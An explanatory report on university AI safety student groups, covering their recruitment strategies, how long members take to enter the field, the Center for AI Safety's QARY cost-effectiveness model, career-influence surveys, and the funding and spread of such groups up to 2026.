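One early proposal was for AI safety groups to stop relying on discussion and copy a career club. In one such club, Machine Learning at Berkeley, about 50 students worked 15 hours a week unpaid, and only about 7% of applicants were accepted. Students joined because the projects made them better at machine learning and often led to published papers. An AI safety group could offer the same benefits while teaching the case for safety. At the University of Southern California, organisers who filled their course with technical projects attracted 30 students with strong machine learning backgrounds in its first semester.

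An organiser from Oxford objected that many of these students mainly want to make AI more capable, and that the group would be training them to do it. Oxford therefore put its research projects after the reading course, so that people with no interest in safety would drop out before the projects began. The proposal's author suggested using a technical training programme as the filter instead, since organisers could see during it who cared about the risks. Harvard and MIT's research programme ran into the same problem, so the Oxford organiser's worry seems justified.

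Georgia Tech's organisers estimate that more than 95% of the new undergraduates who volunteer for research have already had some exposure to it, so a first research project is worth less to them than it sounds. The organisers think a first published paper on AI safety would help students much more, but most of their own projects failed to produce one.

Other organisers expect AI to transform the world soon, so they would focus on people who can contribute quickly. The advice from early 2025 was to prioritise graduate students and skilled researchers who could do important work within two or three years, and to steer some other technical students towards governance. Yixiong and Parv similarly argued that a good first-year undergraduate needs at least two years to become skilled enough for industry, whereas most graduate students only have to refocus their research.

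A commenter on the early 2025 advice disagreed, arguing that people with little experience in AI safety have often produced some of the best work and that undergraduates might be the better choice over two years. Graduate students are also hard to attract, as the 13 groups agreed. Georgia Tech did fairly well at this in 2025–26, accepting 52 master's students and 20 doctoral students alongside 70 undergraduates.

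### How long it takes

An organiser at the University of Chicago, commenting on Yixiong and Parv's review, estimated that a first research project can bring forward a student's entry into the field by about a year. The organiser thought a complete beginner would still probably need three years or more to join an organisation that does good safety research, but admitted to being biased by expecting AI to develop much more slowly than most people who run these groups do.

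Those three years now look long. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, the company already has an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A student who started from nothing in September 2026 and took three years would be ready in September 2029, a year and a half after OpenAI's target date.

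The student could still be useful, because OpenAI wants the automated researcher to work under human supervision, and somebody has to judge whether its safety research is any good. But supervising research usually takes more experience than doing small pieces of it, and most beginners learn by doing the small pieces. Policy and operations jobs may be less exposed to automation, which is one argument for the broader range of careers Chen had in mind.

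Some students move much faster than the Chicago estimate. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which looks for founders of new groups, reports that top students often go from vague interest to a full-time job in 6 to 12 months. Kairos (2026), which funds and advises the groups, now estimates that its most promising people take five to nine months to have an impact, down from an earlier estimate of one to three years. In its programme for student organisers, the most promising are roughly the top 30%. These students already run groups, and Kairos chose them partly for their ability.

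Kairos attributes most of the change to urgency, and says more people are dropping out of university or leaving well-paid jobs to work on safety. Three Chicago students had already dropped out when the organiser commented. Kairos once considered moving away from early-career people because they might take too long, but it is now expanding its work with university groups.

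## How much difference the groups made, and at what cost

More than 15 members of the Georgia Tech group got outside jobs or fellowships in a year, but some of them would have got them without the group. If ten of the 15 were going to apply anyway and were good enough to get in, the group added five people to the field. It may also have helped the other ten start sooner. Catherine Brewer, who now works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, guessed in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that being around people at Oxford who were already thinking about AI safety had saved perhaps six months.

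A placement can also displace another applicant. When an employer has one opening, the field gains only the difference between the person hired and the runner-up. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, that difference is often large, because few applicants have what employers want.

The groups also took up time that organisers could have spent on research. The 130 hours a week at Harvard and MIT would come to about 3,900 hours over 30 teaching weeks, or roughly two years of full-time work.

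### The Center for AI Safety's estimate

In July 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does research and field-building, published *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*. It uses a model to estimate what a group at a top university achieves with a year's budget of $350,000. The group is hypothetical, a composite of groups like those at Harvard, MIT and Stanford. The model counts only technical research, so a member who goes into policy or operations adds nothing to the estimated benefit.

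The model measures benefits in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is 2,000 hours of research done today by a scientist of average ability for the machine learning field, working at peak productivity. The topic must be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to stop AI systems failing on inputs designed to fool them. Other work counts for more or less than this. An hour of a professor's time is worth ten of a scientist's, while an hour from an engineer or a doctoral student is worth a tenth. For each participant, the model calculates:

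QARYs = job weight × ability × the sum over 60 years of (research time × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI)

It does this once with the group and once without it, and the difference is the group's benefit.

The first version of the estimate assumes that every participant has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and 58 years of work after graduation. It also assumes that the group leads them to work on adversarial robustness instead of something irrelevant to safety. Each participant therefore adds 0.02 × 58, or 1.16 QARYs. The group adds about 180 QARYs in total, which implies roughly 155 new students.

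The model then replaces the flat 2% with estimates of how many participants would get into good doctoral programmes and research jobs, with and without the group. The total falls slightly, to 170. Adjusting for participants' ability and the relevance of their research raises it to 980. The model treats undergraduates as about average in ability and doctoral students as one and a half times average, so most of the increase comes from assuming that members will work on topics much more relevant than adversarial robustness.

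The last step cuts the 980 to 50. It allows for people being less productive early in their careers, for some leaving AI, and for research losing 20% of its value with each year's delay. A year of research done five years from now is therefore worth about 0.33 (0.8⁵) of a year done today. A 40-year career that starts in five years is worth only about 1.6 years of research done today, even if the researcher is always at peak productivity. If it starts next year, it is worth about four.

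The final figure is 50 QARYs for $350,000, or about 140 per $1 million. Put another way, a QARY costs $7,000, and each new student yields about a third of one. The model gives these figures for other ways of spending the money:

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stipends for undergraduate researchers | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Funding a talented scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
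| Top university group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Funding a talented doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship for high school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |

The summer course was the Center's own and has since been discontinued. It did badly because it changed participants' later research so little. The stipends went to undergraduates who already had a research opportunity, while most groups work with students at an earlier stage.

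One commenter couldn't see how a single year of funding could buy 84 years of research. The model assumes a scientist ten times as able as average, on a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, who would otherwise have done nothing useful for safety. Those two factors multiply to 100, and small deductions for timing and productivity reduce this to 84. With a scientist of average ability, the 170 would fall to 17, far below the student group's figure.

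### How far to trust the 140

In their post, the modellers call their inputs "first-pass guesses". People at the Center or in other programmes supplied most of them after a moment's thought, and the modellers then adjusted them to be consistent with each other. Relevance is the most troublesome input, because switching between two plausible views of which research matters can change the result a thousandfold. The gap between 140 and 170 therefore means very little, and even the gap between 140 and 19 could disappear with different guesses.

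The discount rate is also open to argument. The Center reasoned that research areas often grow exponentially, so early arrivals have more influence. Others would say the most useful work has to wait for more advanced systems. At very high discount rates, the student group ranks first among the four student programmes because its doctoral students start research soon. At very low rates, it ties for last. If AI will soon do much of this research itself, as OpenAI intends, 20% looks too low to carry over from 2023. A higher rate would reduce the 50 QARYs but improve the group's standing against the other student programmes.

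The model can't show whether groups change careers, because the size of that change is one of its inputs. Readers most need to know which inputs came from programmes' own data and which from the Center's opinions, as one commenter asked. Another commenter found ability set to one throughout the public code and wondered where the scientist's tenfold ability came from.

The model is more helpful for estimating what organisers gave up, though it counts this only as wages. If their research time is worth a tenth of a scientist's, as a doctoral student's is, the two years of work at Harvard and MIT displaced 0.2 QARYs of research. If the research were on a topic ten times as relevant, the loss would be two QARYs. Both figures are small compared with 50 QARYs, so the lost research is a serious objection only if the group achieves far less than the model assumes, or if an organiser is exceptionally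 good at research. Chen made an exception for such people.

### Asking people who entered the field

Funders have also tried to measure the effect of groups by asking people how they came to their work. In autumn 2020 Open Philanthropy surveyed 217 people who it thought would do an unusual amount of good, most of whom worked on or were interested in improving the long-term future. When asked for the few things that had affected them most, they named EA groups more often than any of the other 33 organisations, writers and programmes on Open Philanthropy's list.

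Groups look less important when small influences are counted as well as large ones. Eli Rose, who ran the survey, reported that groups and discussion platforms together got 10 to 20% of the credit, compared with 60 to 70% for organisations. Some of this difference is because the figure for organisations combines many separate ones.

University groups received 64% to 76% of the credit that respondents gave to groups of any kind. The groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard alone received 44% to 53%. These were older than many of the others, so they had more time to influence people. A fair number of respondents had founded or run the groups they praised. The survey came two years before Chen's post and mostly captured influences from 2015 to 2018, so it is evidence about EA clubs. But it gives some reason to doubt that a new group at an ordinary university will do as well as Harvard's.

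In *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring*, the AI Safety Seeding Initiative says that in 2023, university groups were the most common career influence on people working on catastrophic risks. It cites a second survey by Open Philanthropy, and *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* gives the figures. The 329 respondents either worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. They named the four most important influences on their careers without being given options to choose from. Eighty-two of them, or 25%, named a university group, compared with 20% for 80,000 Hours and 12% for EA conferences.

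The published results don't separate AI safety groups from EA clubs. The survey mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when there were few AI safety groups, so most of the 82 probably had an EA club in mind. Open Philanthropy also found some respondents through field-building organisations, and knowing that it was running the survey may have reminded people of projects it had funded.

A more basic problem is that both surveys mostly reached people who had entered the field or were on their way. Eighty-two successes would be excellent if 500 students had passed through the groups and poor if 50,000 had, but the survey can't show how many did. Rose acknowledged that the 2020 results were mainly about success stories and missed anyone whom a group had put off entirely.

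Individual accounts at least describe how a group could have made the difference. When Adam Kaufman joined Harvard's reading group, he already thought superintelligence would be frightening, but he expected it to be a long way off. He made most of his close friends there. At a retreat he talked to Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. Kaufman now works for Redwood. He thinks that without the club he would have been "more depressed and confused". Gabriel Wu, the former Harvard director now at OpenAI, remembers older students making sure he applied for things. These accounts are believable, but the writer who collected them chose people whose work seemed valuable and admits to some cherry-picking.

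### Whether a central course could do the job

In early 2022, when some EA organisers were considering shifting their clubs' focus to AI safety, a critic argued that a campus community was the wrong model. Anthropic and Redwood were getting about a hundred applicants for each technical opening. The critic thought a club would struggle to hold together if fewer than 1% of its members could get jobs in its subject, and that organisers would waste a lot of time on the rest. Cambridge's online course and workshops for students from many universities could do most of what a club did, with far fewer organiser hours.

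An organiser at Georgia Tech replied that the two employers attracted so many weak applicants because they listed hardly any firm requirements. Ordinary AI clubs do well even though good AI jobs are also hard to get. Students are more likely to get involved in something local and in person, although adding weekly lunches to an online course could make up some of the difference. Chen partly agreed with both sides, since he recommended advertising Cambridge's course wherever nobody had time to run one.

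80,000 Hours reports that BlueDot Impact, which runs courses centrally, has since taught more than 7,000 people with a team of seven, and that nearly 1,000 of those people now have full-time AI safety roles. It reasons that if the courses made each of them just 10% more likely to enter the field, that is worth nearly 100 careers. The arithmetic is right (about 909 would have entered anyway, leaving 91), but the 10% is only an illustration. Under the same assumption, Georgia Tech's group would be responsible for between one and two of its 15 placements.

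80,000 Hours also estimates that the field had just over 1,000 full-time people in 2025. Even if the field has grown a good deal since, a large share of the people in it must have taken a BlueDot course. When nearly everyone takes the course at some point, having taken it is weak evidence of why a person joined.

In the 2023 survey, only five respondents named the online version of AGI Safety Fundamentals among their top influences. The comparison with university clubs isn't fair, because the online course was still new and the clubs had been around for years. Nobody seems to have compared similar students who took a central course with students who joined a campus group. My guess is that a central course teaches the material more cheaply and a group is better at what Kaufman and Wu describe.

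The critic's point about jobs has become stronger for research. Kairos and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, expect fellowships to train about 2,000 AI safety researchers in 2026. The whole field had fewer people than that in 2025, by 80,000 Hours' rough count. Kairos and Constellation expect only about 300 fellows in other kinds of work. One policy institute received thousands of applications for a fellowship but only a few qualified ones for a job helping to run it. Leading a student group is good practice for that sort of job, but most of the organisers Kairos has supported have gone into research.

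### How neglected the groups are now

Chen counted 16 groups in June 2022 and about 30 that November. Kairos later reported that its mentoring programme for organisers had supported people at more than 35 universities. It said the programme's successor, the Pathfinder Fellowship, had 65 fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries in autumn 2025. These counts aren't quite comparable, because Chen included EA clubs with AI safety activities and Pathfinder only includes groups it supports. But the number of groups has probably at least tripled since he wrote.

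Support for the groups has also become more organised. Kairos began in 2024 and took over the mentoring programme from the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports EA groups. In 2025 Open Philanthropy closed its programme for funding university groups and handed most of that work to Kairos. Open Philanthropy said it valued the groups as highly as before, but thought organisers needed more active help than it could give.

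Pathfinder provides both money and mentoring. As Kairos described it in 2025, a group gets $500 to start, then funding for a budget its organisers draw up with an experienced mentor. Some graduate students can also get a stipend. Kairos expected to fund groups at about the same level as Open Philanthropy had.

Pathfinder has since grown from 15 organisers a semester to more than 100, and Kairos (2026) has raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving to fund all its work for two years. Kairos plans to hire staff for a groups team and pay regional organisers to serve several universities each. It has identified about 80 people who took full-time jobs at leading AI safety organisations after one of its programmes, and attributes a large fraction of these careers mainly to its own efforts. The 80 include people from SPAR, its much larger research programme, so we can't tell from this figure what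 student groups achieved.

The Seeding Initiative, which Kairos funds, counted groups at only 37 of the top 100 US universities in 2026. It finds founders and helps them recruit co-founders and apply to Pathfinder. Students at the University of Pennsylvania, one of its priority universities, have begun organising and say the initiative pushed them to start.

Its list of 36 universities without groups includes New York University (NYU) and the University of Southern California (USC). Chen had counted NYU's EA club among his groups in 2022, and USC also used to have a group, so both universities apparently lost these groups. The total number of groups can rise even when many close, and keeping an existing group running may be as neglected as starting a new one.

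Students are also much more likely to have heard of AI safety than they were in 2022. SPAR received 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and many applicants said recent AI incidents had caught their interest. So groups now make less difference by telling students that the problem exists. They may still make a large difference by helping interested students find a mentor or a first project, especially on a campus where nobody else works on safety.

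### Bad impressions and capabilities work

Chen feared that clumsy groups would put people off AI safety, and that some recruits would work on making AI more powerful instead. There is little direct evidence on either risk. 80,000 Hours thinks people rarely give up on the subject after one bad introduction, but it admits that people who never get involved are hard to survey. It also warns that the most capable students may be the easiest to discourage, since they have other good options.

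Some academics have a poor opinion of AI safety as a field. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compares the old suspicion of the field to how people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". The article describes a community whose members often live together, share a few funders and publish on their own forums. Some language researchers complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore the established conferences and reinvent existing methods.

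None of this is about student groups in particular, and the field had this reputation before most of them existed. But the groups recruit, and their courses have drawn heavily on the same forums, so they could easily make the reputation worse. They could also help, because they put students interested in safety in the same buildings as professors who would challenge them. Students are still coming despite the damage, and Transformer also reports that applications to MATS have risen about twentyfold in three years.

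The best figures on capabilities work (work to make AI more powerful) also come from MATS. In the discussion under *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, one commenter cited a survey of MATS alumni in which 78% were doing alignment research and 1.4% were working on capabilities. A commenter from MATS gave a less favourable figure from later career data, with eight alumni in safety jobs for each one in capabilities. Student groups may well do worse, because MATS selects people who have already chosen safety, while the research programme at Harvard and MIT attracted many students who were mainly excited about AI. No group seems to have published a count of members who went into capabilities, and we can't work one out from a list of employers because OpenAI and Anthropic hire for both.

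With eight safety researchers for every capabilities researcher, a programme does more good than harm unless each capabilities researcher does over eight times as much damage as a safety researcher does good. The MATS commenter thinks the damage is far smaller, and that one extra safety researcher could make up for about 100 in capabilities. Another commenter objected that some alignment research speeds up AI, so some of the people counted as safety researchers may belong in the other group. A third argued that worries about existential risk led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that recruiting people to the cause has probably done net harm so far. The post's writer replied that anyone who blames field-building for those companies must also credit it with the movement that warned about the risks, and that so much money now goes into AI that a few more recruits will hardly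 speed it up.
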